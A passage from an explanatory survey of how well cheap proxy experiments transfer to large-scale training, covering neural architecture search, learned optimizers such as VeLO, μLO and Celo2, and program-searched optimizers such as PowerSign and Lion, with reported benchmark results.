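The learning-rate schedule of a short run mattered more than the run's length. Training usually lowers the learning rate gradually, and much of the final accuracy appears only near the end of that decline. Accuracy after a complete 12-epoch run, in which the learning rate fell to zero, had a correlation of 0.91 with final CIFAR-10 accuracy. Accuracy from a 200-epoch run stopped after 12 epochs had a correlation of 0.75, and stopping after 100 epochs raised it only to 0.79. The complete short run on CIFAR-10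 also predicted accuracy on the small ImageNet better (a correlation of about 0.9) than full training on CIFAR-10 did.

Dong and Yang used these 12-epoch runs to compare search methods, repeating each one 500 times. An evolutionary search on CIFAR-10 found cells that averaged 93.92% accuracy there, against 93.70% for random search and 94.37% for the best cell in the search space. On the small ImageNet, the same cells averaged 45.54%, against 44.57% for random search and 47.31% for the best cell. The advantage over random search grew from 0.22 to 0.97 points, but the gap to the best cell also grew, from 0.45 to 1.77 points. A hand-designed residual network narrowly beat the evolved cells on CIFAR-10 and lost to them by almost two points on the small ImageNet. All three datasets consist of tiny images, so this is a milder test of transfer than NASNet's.

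### Shared weights

Weight sharing avoids training each candidate architecture separately. The researcher builds one large network that contains every candidate as a path through it. Each training batch updates the weights along one path or a blend of paths. After training, the search scores a candidate by running its path with the shared weights. Li and Talwalkar estimate that evaluating one architecture on CIFAR-10 took four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping, and about 48 seconds with weight sharing.

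However, no single set of weights suits every candidate. Yu and colleagues compared shared-weight rankings with true ones and found a τ of 0.441 for the smallest cells in NAS-Bench-101 but only 0.195 for the largest. For a family of 32 small recurrent networks, τ was −0.004, no better than chance. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) reports better figures, between 0.42 and 0.64, on NAS-Bench-201 and reduced versions of it. The rankings can also be unstable. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes one case in which τ moved between 0.1 and 0.7 during the last ten epochs of training, so the result depended on when the search stopped.

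Small implementation details matter too. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using their average and spread. These statistics can come from the current batch or from a running record kept during training. In a shared network, the running record mixes statistics from many architectures and fits none of them. When Dong and Yang switched from the running record to the current batch, the correlation between shared-weight and true accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.90 for a method called SETN.

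Despite that high correlation, the architectures that SETN chose with statistics from the current batch averaged only 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs, well below random search with 12-epoch training. One possible reason is range restriction. NAS-Bench-201 contains many very bad networks, including some with no working connections, and these raise the overall correlation because they are easy to spot.

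### Scores without training

Zero-cost proxies score a network before any training, usually from a single forward and backward pass. One of the most widely used is synflow. It replaces all weights with their absolute values, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and sums the products. The sum roughly measures how much signal can flow through the network. Synflow uses no images, so its score doesn't depend on what the images in a dataset contain.

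*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between synflow and CIFAR-10 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) reached 0.82 on the same benchmark with a vote among several such scores. They measured only 0.61 for EcoNAS-style reduced training, which had scored 0.85 on the 50 networks its creators used. So a proxy's quality may also fail to carry over to a new search space, and researchers should measure it again there.

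Zero-cost proxies vary even more. In *GreenMachine* (2024), synflow's correlation for different cell layouts ranged from 0.50 to 0.91, depending on the dataset and the architectures sampled. *ParZC* (2024) reports that several of the stronger zero-cost proxies correlate poorly with accuracy in the NASNet and ENAS search spaces. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) lists correlations from −0.26 to 0.65 for 100 random networks from another space. A negative correlation means the proxy tended to score worse networks higher.

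*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* suggests that the share of true top performers among the architectures a proxy ranks highest may be more useful than a correlation over all candidates, because a search needs only the best architectures. Dong and Yang found that correlations on NAS-Bench-201 dropped sharply when they kept only the best architectures, as expected from range restriction. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), a study of networks that label every pixel of an image, scores from short and longer training had a correlation of 0.90 for 20 random architectures, but only 0.73 for 20 that a trained controller had picked. Range restriction would produce a drop of that size if the controller's picks had about half the spread in scores of the random ones.

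### Searches for language-model architectures

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) also applied architecture search to the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. It scored candidates directly on a large English–German translation task and gave more training to the promising ones. The winner matched the quality of a large standard Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters and did better on three other language tasks.

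So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) provide a clearer case of transfer across scale. They evolved Transformer programs on small language models, then tested the result, Primer, on much larger ones. Most of the gain came from two simple changes. One squares the output of the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The other adds a short convolution inside the attention layers, so that each position mixes in information from its neighbours. At 500 million parameters, Primer reached the same loss as a standard Transformer with a quarter of the training compute. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the compute to match the Transformer's performance on tasks with a single worked example. NVIDIA later used the squared ReLU in Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. This shows that the change works at a very large scale, but not that it keeps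 its original advantage there.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-implemented many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor or had been developed in the same codebase. People had designed most of these changes by hand, so failure to transfer is not limited to automated search. The benefit of a change can depend on the software and settings used to first test it, as well as on model size.

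The best architecture can also depend on model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. Testing each finalist at several sizes can reveal such a change in ranking, although the ranking may still change beyond the largest size tested.

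More recent searches have used this kind of staging. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) had AI agents propose new architectures and tested them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, keeping fewer designs at each larger size. The agents produced over 1,000 designs that the system could pretrain, and the best beat known architectures such as Mamba-2 on six of nine benchmarks. The largest models had only about a thousandth of Nemotron-4's 340 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of which design would perform best at that scale.

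Work from 2026 still uses low-compute scores to choose finalists and full training to choose among them. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a planner divides a network into 10 to 20 slots with four to eight options each, which allows at least a million combinations. The search tests no more than 160 of them in a phase and then retrains the top eight on the full schedule. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) scores candidates with shared weights, then ranks the leading ones again independently before it trains the final network. These extra steps correct for short schedules and shared weights, but not for a ranking that changes at a model size the search never reached.

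## Optimizers that are themselves neural networks

Architecture search transfers only a design to the target task, while a learned optimizer also brings its trained weights. The optimizer is a small neural network that computes every update of the target run, so an error at one step changes the inputs to the next and can build up over thousands of steps.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the modern form of neural-network optimizers in 2016, in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) describes this optimizer as an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, that acts on each parameter separately. Because the same small network handles every parameter, it can be applied to models of any size, though it may not train them well.

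### From gradient to update

Many recent learned optimizers build on a simpler design from *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes this design in detail. At each training step, the optimizer collects 39 numbers, called features, for every parameter. They include the parameter's value, its gradient, three running averages of past gradients that fade at different speeds, and a running average of squared gradients. Other features summarize the squared gradients in the parameter's row and column of its weight matrix, or encode how many steps have passed.

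A network with two layers of four units turns these features into a direction d and a magnitude m. The parameter then changes by

Δθ = −0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

For example, if d = 2 and m = 0, the parameter falls by 0.002. Adam also computes its step from running averages, but it uses a fixed formula, while this optimizer uses a neural network with fewer than 200 trained weights, written φ.

Meta-training sets φ by lowering the rule's score J(φ), which is the average loss over an unrolled run (an inner run of T steps). Andrychowicz and colleagues found the gradient of this score by backpropagation through the unrolled steps. Over long runs such gradients become very noisy, because every step depends on all the earlier ones. Most later work uses evolution strategies instead, which adds small random changes εᵢ to φ, repeats the training run with each, and estimates

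∇J(φ) ≈ (1 / nσ²) Σᵢ J(φ + εᵢ) εᵢ

where n is the number of trials and σ the typical size of a change. Suppose that φ is a single number. Raising it by 0.01 gives an average loss of 2.30, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 2.34. With σ = 0.01, the estimated slope is −2, so the outer loop raises φ.

Each trial needs a whole training run. A variant called persistent evolution strategies saves compute by updating φ after every short segment, such as 50 steps, without restarting the inner model. It keeps a running sum of the changes applied, so the estimate still accounts for their delayed effects.

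### Why short runs favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that stopping inner runs early pushes the outer loop toward learning rates that are too small. They analysed the bias on a noisy quadratic loss, and a version with two parameters is enough to show how it arises:

L = ½θ₁² + 0.005θ₂²

The loss is steep in θ₁, where the gradient carries random noise with variance 1, and shallow in θ₂, where it has no noise. Training starts at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 10, so the loss is 0.5, and all of it comes from the shallow direction. With a constant learning rate η, the expected loss after T steps is

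½ · η/(2 − η) · [1 − (1 − η)²ᵀ] + ½ (1 − 0.01η)²ᵀ

The first term is the loss caused by noise in the steep direction, which large steps raise almost at once. The second is the remaining distance in the shallow direction, which large steps reduce only slowly. The best rate is about 0.01 for a 10-step run, in which the loss barely changes, and about 0.44 for a 100-step run, in which the loss falls to 0.35. A 100-step run at the rate chosen for 10 steps would end with a loss of 0.49.

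Learning-rate schedules have the same bias. At the end of the 100-step run with a learning rate of 0.44, noise accounts for about 0.14 of the loss, and lowering the rate would remove about three-quarters of that within ten steps. Cutting the rate therefore looks good over a short horizon, even when the cut comes far too early and leaves the run unconverged along the shallow direction.

On standard datasets, Wu and colleagues found that meta-optimization with a horizon of 100 steps chose learning rates multiple orders of magnitude too small. One remedy is a longer horizon, which VeLO used despite the extra compute. Celo2 avoids much of the problem by not learning the learning rate.

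### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

VeLO, which a Google team released in 2022, remains the largest attempt to get transfer from broad meta-training. The team used 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers, with randomly chosen sizes and settings. The team also altered many of the tasks, for example by rescaling weights or changing numerical precision.

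In VeLO, a 512-unit LSTM takes in information about each weight matrix as a whole, the current loss, and the fraction of the run completed. It generates the weights of a four-unit network that updates the individual parameters. The user has to state the planned number of steps in advance so that VeLO can compute the fraction completed. Unlike most earlier learned optimizers, VeLO was meta-trained on the loss at the end of complete runs, which avoids the bias toward quick gains. It learned to increase its step size early in a run and reduce it near the end without any built-in schedule.

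The main test in *VeLO* used 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training, each trainable on one chip in under an hour. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and more than four times faster on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, one VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 hyperparameter trials with NAdamW, a variant of Adam. VeLO also did well on some model families absent from meta-training, including networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

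VeLO performed less well on larger models. In image recognition, it matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smaller vision Transformers but fell behind on those with about 300 million and 650 million parameters. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until the team added weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, training was unstable even with weight decay, and VeLO, despite using batches four times as large, did worse than an untuned Adafactor (another hand-designed optimizer). Few of the meta-training tasks used models with even 25 million parameters.

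VeLO also performed worse on long runs, even though its fine-tuning included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts crystal properties, it reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than a tuned baseline did in 184,000. But in runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and worse than in its own shorter runs.

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. VeLO was then used to train a simulated four-legged robot with two methods. With one, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam. With the other, it only stood still. VeLO did match tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter model that plays Atari games, but that model learns by predicting recorded play, so its training resembles language modelling more than trial and error.

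### An independent test

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: advertisement clicks, medical scans, ImageNet photographs and molecules. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings by measuring how long each optimizer took to reach a target result on each workload. An optimizer that was always the fastest scored 1, and one that never reached the target in time scored 0.

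| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO did poorly on training loss, which its meta-training had optimized, but much better on validation data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several workloads were prone to overfitting, so reducing the training loss less could help on new data. VeLO's slower steps may have had the same effect as early stopping. This benefit may not extend to language-model pretraining, where models often see each text only once. The comparison also covers only four workloads, so a single changed result can move a score by up to 0.25.

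The planned number of steps was effectively a hyperparameter. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisement clicks, while with 75% of that number it reached the target for clicks but missed the one for molecules.

The choice of baseline mattered too. In the original MLCommons tests, VeLO lost to the best of 20 Adam trials on only one of six tasks, the molecule task. In the fixed-step comparison by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task, out of four tasks. Their results cast doubt on VeLO as a general replacement for Adam, but not on its gains on small tasks similar to those used in its meta-training.

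### Why width breaks a learned rule

The same change to each weight usually has a larger effect in a wider network. A unit in a hidden layer sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Updates tend to align with the inputs, so their contributions add up and the change in the sum grows as n. If every weight moves by 0.001 and every input is 1, the sum changes by 0.128 in a unit with 128 inputs and by 8.192 in a unit with 8,192 inputs. Training a learned optimizer only on narrow networks doesn't teach it to take smaller steps in wide ones.

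Adam has the same problem, which is why its best learning rate normally depends on width. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021, corrects for it. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, adapted μP to learned optimizers. For hidden layers, they divide the learned update by the number of inputs n:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − (1/n) · α λ₁ d exp(λ₂ m)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the small constants from before, and α is a per-matrix learning rate that VeLO's architecture produces and the simpler design fixes at 1. In the example, both units now change by 0.001. Two further rules give the random initial weights of hidden and input layers a variance of 1/n and divide the output layer's result by n. Thérien and colleagues proved that these rules are sufficient for μP with both optimizer designs, assuming that weights and inputs line up during training.

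### μLO on wider, deeper and longer runs

In their main experiment, Thérien and colleagues isolated the effect of μP by meta-training learned optimizers with and without it on the same tasks and with the same compute. The tasks were to train image classifiers with three fully connected layers, 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide, for 1,000 steps. Meta-training the simpler design took about 100 GPU-hours.

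They then trained much wider networks for 5,000 steps, including vision Transformers and language models. Without μP, the learned optimizers often diverged or stopped making progress. The table gives average ranks by training loss (1 is best) over five kinds of task, each at the largest width tested.

| Optimizer | Average rank among six |
|---|---|
| Simple learned optimizer with μP | 1.6 |
| VeLO architecture with μP | 2.0 |
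| Adam with μP | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| Simple learned optimizer without μP | 5.2 |
| VeLO architecture without μP | 5.8 |

The comparison between learned optimizers is strong evidence for μP because those optimizers had the same meta-training. The lead over AdamW is less certain. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings for each hand-designed optimizer on every kind of task, but only at width 1,024, and they did not retune AdamW for wider networks. The ranks also don't show how large the differences in loss were.

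The μP versions also trained networks with 16 layers, about five times as many as in meta-training, and stayed stable for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon. In the longer runs, the best optimizer without μP made no progress on a vision Transformer, became unstable on a language model, and diverged after 8,000 steps on a fully connected network. The theory behind μP covers only width, so it does not explain these gains. An earlier version of the paper, *Train Small, Generalize Large* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), links the gains to steadier signals inside the trained networks, but does not establish whether the steadiness was a cause or a symptom.

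That version also compared the new optimizers with the original VeLO, which had used about 25,000 times as much compute. The μP optimizers did better on fully connected networks 8,192 units wide, which resembled their meta-training tasks. VeLO did better on a language model 3,072 units wide, probably because its meta-training had included language models. μP kept the steps from becoming too large, but it couldn't replace meta-training on a different kind of task.

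### How Celo2 computes a step

Celo, a 2025 optimizer from largely the same group as Celo2, cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. It beat tuned baselines on a range of tasks but did not generalize to large ones. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this failure to Celo's learned schedule, so in Celo2 they kept the learned update rule but let the user set the step size.

Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four tasks. In each task, a small fully connected network classified images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects or house numbers, all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and meta-training used persistent evolution strategies to minimize the average loss. To vary the tasks, the researchers multiplied the networks' initial parameters by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000, a technique they call task augmentation.

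On a target model, Celo2 does the following at each step:

1. It updates its running averages of gradients and squared gradients.
2. For each weight matrix, it assembles the features and rescales each one to a standard size.
3. A network with two layers of eight units turns the features into one number per parameter. Together these numbers form a proposed update Δ.
4. The optimizer evens out the directions of Δ as Muon does, a step called orthogonalization.
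5. It divides Δ by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry.
6. It subtracts ηΔ from the weights, along with a small weight-decay term, where η is the learning rate the user has chosen.

Embeddings (the tables that turn words into vectors) and one-dimensional parameters such as biases get ordinary AdamW updates instead.

Steps 4 and 5 greatly limit the harm the network can do. If its outputs are a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar model, the division still scales the typical entry of the update to η. Orthogonalization also removes any learned tendency to take longer steps in some directions than in others. The network still determines the directions, however, and poor ones could slow training.

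### Results from 8×8 images to a billion parameters

The largest target was a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Celo2 trained it stably and reached a lower validation loss than AdamW and VeLO. On ImageNet, Moudgil and colleagues trained a vision Transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's meta-training had included vision Transformers and small ImageNet images. In reinforcement learning on three Atari games, Celo2 performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

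These were large jumps from tiny image classifiers, but language models had already influenced the design. The researchers compared versions of Celo2 on a 30-million-parameter language model, using a simpler variant without orthogonalization or AdamW:

| Version of the simpler variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| 32 units per layer | 3.869 |
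| Slower-fading average of squared gradients (0.999 instead of 0.95) | 3.893 |
| Learned magnitude as well as direction | 3.900 |
| No division by root mean square | 3.961 |
| Division added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

The update rule's weights were meta-trained without text, but the rule's size, features and output form were chosen partly by how well they worked on text. The larger language models are therefore a fair test of transfer to greater size, but not a fully held-out test of transfer from images to language. ImageNet and Atari are closer to held-out tests.

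The AdamW baseline raises a similar concern. In the language-model tests, its average of squared gradients used a decay rate of 0.999, which updates the average more slowly than Celo2's 0.95. Moudgil and colleagues call 0.95 the standard choice in recent language models. They did tune AdamW further, starting from settings that earlier work had found with larger budgets, but a better decay rate might have reduced Celo2's lead.

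### What did not have to transfer

Users of Celo2 still have to tune the learning rate for each target. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values between 0.00001 and 0.001 on each one, and for language models they also tried three values of weight decay. The best learning rate fell by a factor of 23, from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion. If meta-training had fixed the rate, the step sizes would probably have been badly wrong on some targets. People also chose the learning rate schedules, such as a short warm-up followed by a gradual decline for the language models.

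These choices removed the part of the problem most exposed to short-horizon bias and the part that had made Celo fail on large tasks. But they also make Celo2 less appealing in practice, because VeLO was meant to train new models without any tuning. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam for its running averages, and orthogonalization makes each step take about 1.3 times as long, though this varies by task.

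A comparison with Muon best indicates how much the learned network adds. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Moudgil and colleagues ran a version of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output rather than an average of past gradients. Its final loss was 3.35588, against 3.35636 for Muon. Default Celo2, which scales its steps differently, finished at 3.36785. Both versions of Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but the first version's final lead of 0.0005 is too small to show that the learned network helped.

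Muon might also have done better with a different learning rate. Of the ten that the researchers list for it, 0.01 worked best, but the next one up is 0.215, so a better value could lie between them. They did not run Muon at 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did, and it beat the related ELO-Celo2 at that size. The evidence that these learned rules beat AdamW on language models is much stronger than the evidence that they beat the best hand-designed alternative.

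### Broader meta-training or a narrower rule

Celo2 achieved with four tiny meta-training tasks what VeLO had not achieved with thousands, which could suggest that task diversity hardly matters. There is good evidence for restricting the update rule. In the μLO experiments, optimizers given the same tasks and compute failed without μP and worked with it. In Celo2, dividing the update by its root mean square lowered the loss by 0.149, and removing the learned magnitude also helped. Larger networks inside the optimizer did slightly worse, as expected if the extra capacity went into details of the proxy tasks, but these small differences were reported without error ranges.

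Diversity still mattered in both cases. Thérien and colleagues got better results on wide networks and long runs when they meta-trained on three widths instead of one, and only the original VeLO, with its much broader meta-training, won on the wide language model. In Celo2's ablations, task augmentation had the largest effect, lowering the loss by 0.605, about four times as much as normalization did. Augmentation adds diversity in the scale of the parameters, one difference between proxy and target, without requiring thousands of realistic tasks.

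The most plausible reading is that the restrictions account for most of the stability at large sizes, while varied meta-training improves the choice of update direction within them. Celo2 and VeLO differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle this, including how the learning rate is set. A cleaner experiment would meta-train Celo2's rule on VeLO's tasks and compare it with the 4.5-hour version and a fully tuned Muon. Moudgil and colleagues leave richer meta-training to future work. If it gave Celo2 a clear lead over Muon, the learned network would be contributing something beyond what the borrowed parts provide.

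## Optimizers written as short programs

Adam is a few lines of arithmetic, and an automated search can look for other rules of the same kind. Such a rule consists of a formula and a few constants, with no trained weights to carry into the target run. Researchers can also read it, delete the parts that do nothing, and repair the parts that fail on larger models.

### PowerSign and AddSign

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network to write update formulas. The network picked two quantities, such as the gradient and its running average, applied a simple function to each, and combined the results, for example by multiplying them. It could repeat these steps up to four times and reuse earlier results. The search spaces typically held between a million and 100 billion formulas.

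The proxy task was to train a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Each candidate first tried seven learning rates for one epoch, so a good formula would not lose just because its steps had the wrong size. One test took less than ten minutes, and a search on 100 CPUs usually converged within a day. The team then trained dozens of the best formulas for 300 epochs on a much larger image network, a Wide ResNet, and singled out two families of rules. Their basic versions are:

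PowerSign: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · exp(sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

AddSign: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

PowerSign and AddSign compare the sign of the current gradient with the sign of m, a running average of past gradients. When the signs match, PowerSign multiplies the step by 2.72 and AddSign doubles it. When they differ, PowerSign divides the step by 2.72 and AddSign skips it.

On the Wide ResNet, versions of both rules reached about 95.4% accuracy, the same as plain gradient descent and better than Adam's 93.9%. This was not a held-out test, because the rules had been chosen partly for their results on that network. On ImageNet, a PowerSign variant trained the phone-sized NASNet-A to 73.9% accuracy, against 73.5% for RMSProp, an older optimizer similar to Adam. PowerSign also raised the score of a Google translation system from 24.5 to 25.0 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations).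 On a small language model it did worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 63.3.

These modest gains did not extend to newer architectures. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) tuned both rules on two vision Transformers. On ImageNet, they were 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than AdamW and also worse than four other hand-designed optimizers. One likely reason is that both rules multiply the raw gradient, so parameters with large gradients still get large steps. Convolutional networks like the one in the proxy task tolerate this much better than Transformers do.

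### The search for Lion

The retest was part of the work that produced Lion (EvoLved Sign Momentum), the best-known optimizer from a program search. Chen and colleagues searched over whole programs instead of single formulas. Each program received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and returned an update and new values for the memory. It could have any number of statements and use any of 45 mathematical functions. Unlike the search by Bello and colleagues, this one could also change how the running averages worked.

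Good programs were rare in this space. The best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW, so the team evolved a population of 1,000 programs that began as copies of AdamW. At each step, the search compared two randomly chosen programs, copied the better one, changed the copy and removed the oldest program. A change could insert a statement, delete one, or alter a function's input or a constant. Evolution clearly beat both random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though each of those had four times as much compute.

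The proxies were versions of the target tasks with smaller models, less data and fewer steps, and each ran in under 20 minutes on one TPU chip. A single search used 100 chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because a quick symbolic check filtered out programs that were equivalent to earlier ones. The team ran five searches, then another round starting from the best program so far, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total. Some target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies and needed days on 512 newer chips.

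With such a large gap, a search can fit its proxies too closely. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, and detected it by also scoring the programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, the score on the larger task began to fall after 15% of the search, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, the decline started only at about 90%, and that run found a better program. About half of 50 runs began to overfit early, and the runs that overfit later tended to find programs that generalized better.

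The team chose among the promising programs by screening them in stages. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy before the team tested it on one a hundred times larger. Because these intermediate tasks influenced the choice of winner, only the later and larger tests were held out.

### From the raw program to a simple rule

About 70% of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect on the output, and software removed them automatically. The surviving program still contained oddities, including a hyperbolic cosine whose result it never used. It also clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, and the researchers deleted both steps after finding no loss of quality without them. The core of what remained was:

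m = 0.101 g + 0.899 v

v = 1.109 m − 0.109 g

update = m / √(m²)

A number divided by its own absolute value is its sign, so the last line is simply sign(m). Substituting the first line into the second gives v = 0.003 g + 0.997 v, an ordinary running average with a long memory. The researchers rounded 0.899 and 1.109 to about 0.9 and 1.1, which turns this into 0.01 g + 0.99 v. Lion's default memory is therefore only about a third as long as the evolved program's. The final rule, with weight decay λ, is:

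cₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (sign(cₜ) + λ θₜ)

mₜ = 0.99 mₜ₋₁ + 0.01 gₜ

Lion benefits from using two averages, which give the current gradient a weight of 10% in the average that sets the step but only 1% in the one stored for later steps. Chen and colleagues tried taking the sign of a single running average instead, with a decay rate of either 0.9 or 0.99. On the smaller vision Transformer, both versions scored about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9% and Lion's 79.5%.

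The evolved program also contained its own learning rate and weight decay, but users set both in Lion. As with Celo2, the step size did not have to transfer from the proxy task to the real target.

### One step of Lion beside one of Adam

The table compares the two rules without weight decay. Adam uses its default settings with a learning rate of 0.001, and Lion uses 0.0001, since it usually needs a rate about ten times smaller.

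| Gradients seen by one parameter | Adam's latest step | Lion's latest step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 on the first step | +0.001 | +0.0001 |
| −0.04 on the first step | +0.001 | +0.0001 |
| −4, then +4 | −0.00005 | −0.0001 |
| −0.04 for a long time, then −4 | +0.0033 | +0.0001 |

On the first step, the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient in either Adam or Lion. The two rules differ on later steps. When a parameter's recent gradients cancel out, Adam barely moves it, while Lion takes a full step in the direction given by the latest gradient. When a gradient is suddenly a hundred times larger than usual, Adam's step more than triples, while Lion's stays the same size.

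Lion's constant step size also makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose that a parameter's true gradient is 0.1 and the random choice of training examples adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore Lion's running average, the measured sign is right 54% of the time. A batch 100 times larger reduces the noise to 0.1 and raises this to 84%. Adam would also benefit from the larger batch, but it already takes smaller steps when the sign keeps changing.

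### Google's results on the target tasks

One of Lion's largest gains in training from scratch on ImageNet was on a vision Transformer with 87 million parameters, which reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) cut the gain from about 2 points to 0.7. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gain was only 0.1 points.

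Chen and colleagues also report that Lion needed up to five times less pre-training compute on JFT, Google's internal image collection. This figure compares models of different sizes. A model of 305 million parameters trained with Lion matched one of 633 million trained with AdamW, with a third of the pre-training compute when measured on the standard ImageNet test and a fifth when measured on a relabelled version. When the models were the same size, Lion's lead in ImageNet accuracy was 0.8 points over AdamW at 305 million parameters and 0.3 points over Adafactor at 1.9 billion. On image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

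The results for language models depended on the dataset. On PG-19, a collection of books, Lion trained a 336-million-parameter model 1.5 times as fast as AdamW and a 731-million-parameter model twice as fast. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor throughout training. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on tasks when given one worked example, though Chen and colleagues say perplexity is arguably more reliable. They suggest that large, high-quality datasets reduce the differences between optimizers.

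The Lion paper also reports that the optimizer's advantage over AdamW depends on batch size. On the 87-million-parameter vision Transformer, AdamW worked best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. Lion led by 2.5 points at 32,000 images, but would probably do no better than AdamW below 64. Lion uses less memory at any batch size because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

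*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that found a related rule, which also uses signs but keeps some of Adam's scaling. Its momentum settings, 0.855 and 0.936, give it a much shorter memory than Lion's. The shorter memory may suit the 500-step runs used in the search, and the paper leaves longer training for future work.

### Lion under independent tuning

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested Lion on language models after tuning every optimizer. One, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. Lion did poorly with 124 million parameters and 16,000 tokens per batch. At 262,000 tokens per batch, it was at least as good as AdamW, even in a long run, as its creators' findings would suggest. But at 720 million parameters it fell behind, even with batches of a million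 tokens.

Lion's ranking also depended on other settings. It beat AdamW on the 124-million-parameter model when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. In short runs, it also beat AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5 (AdamW's usual value is 0.1). It diverged at a learning rate of 0.002, where some other optimizers performed best, and needed a lower rate when the model grew from 124 million to 210 million parameters.

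Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer more systematically. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters for six more. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. When each was tuned separately, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size.

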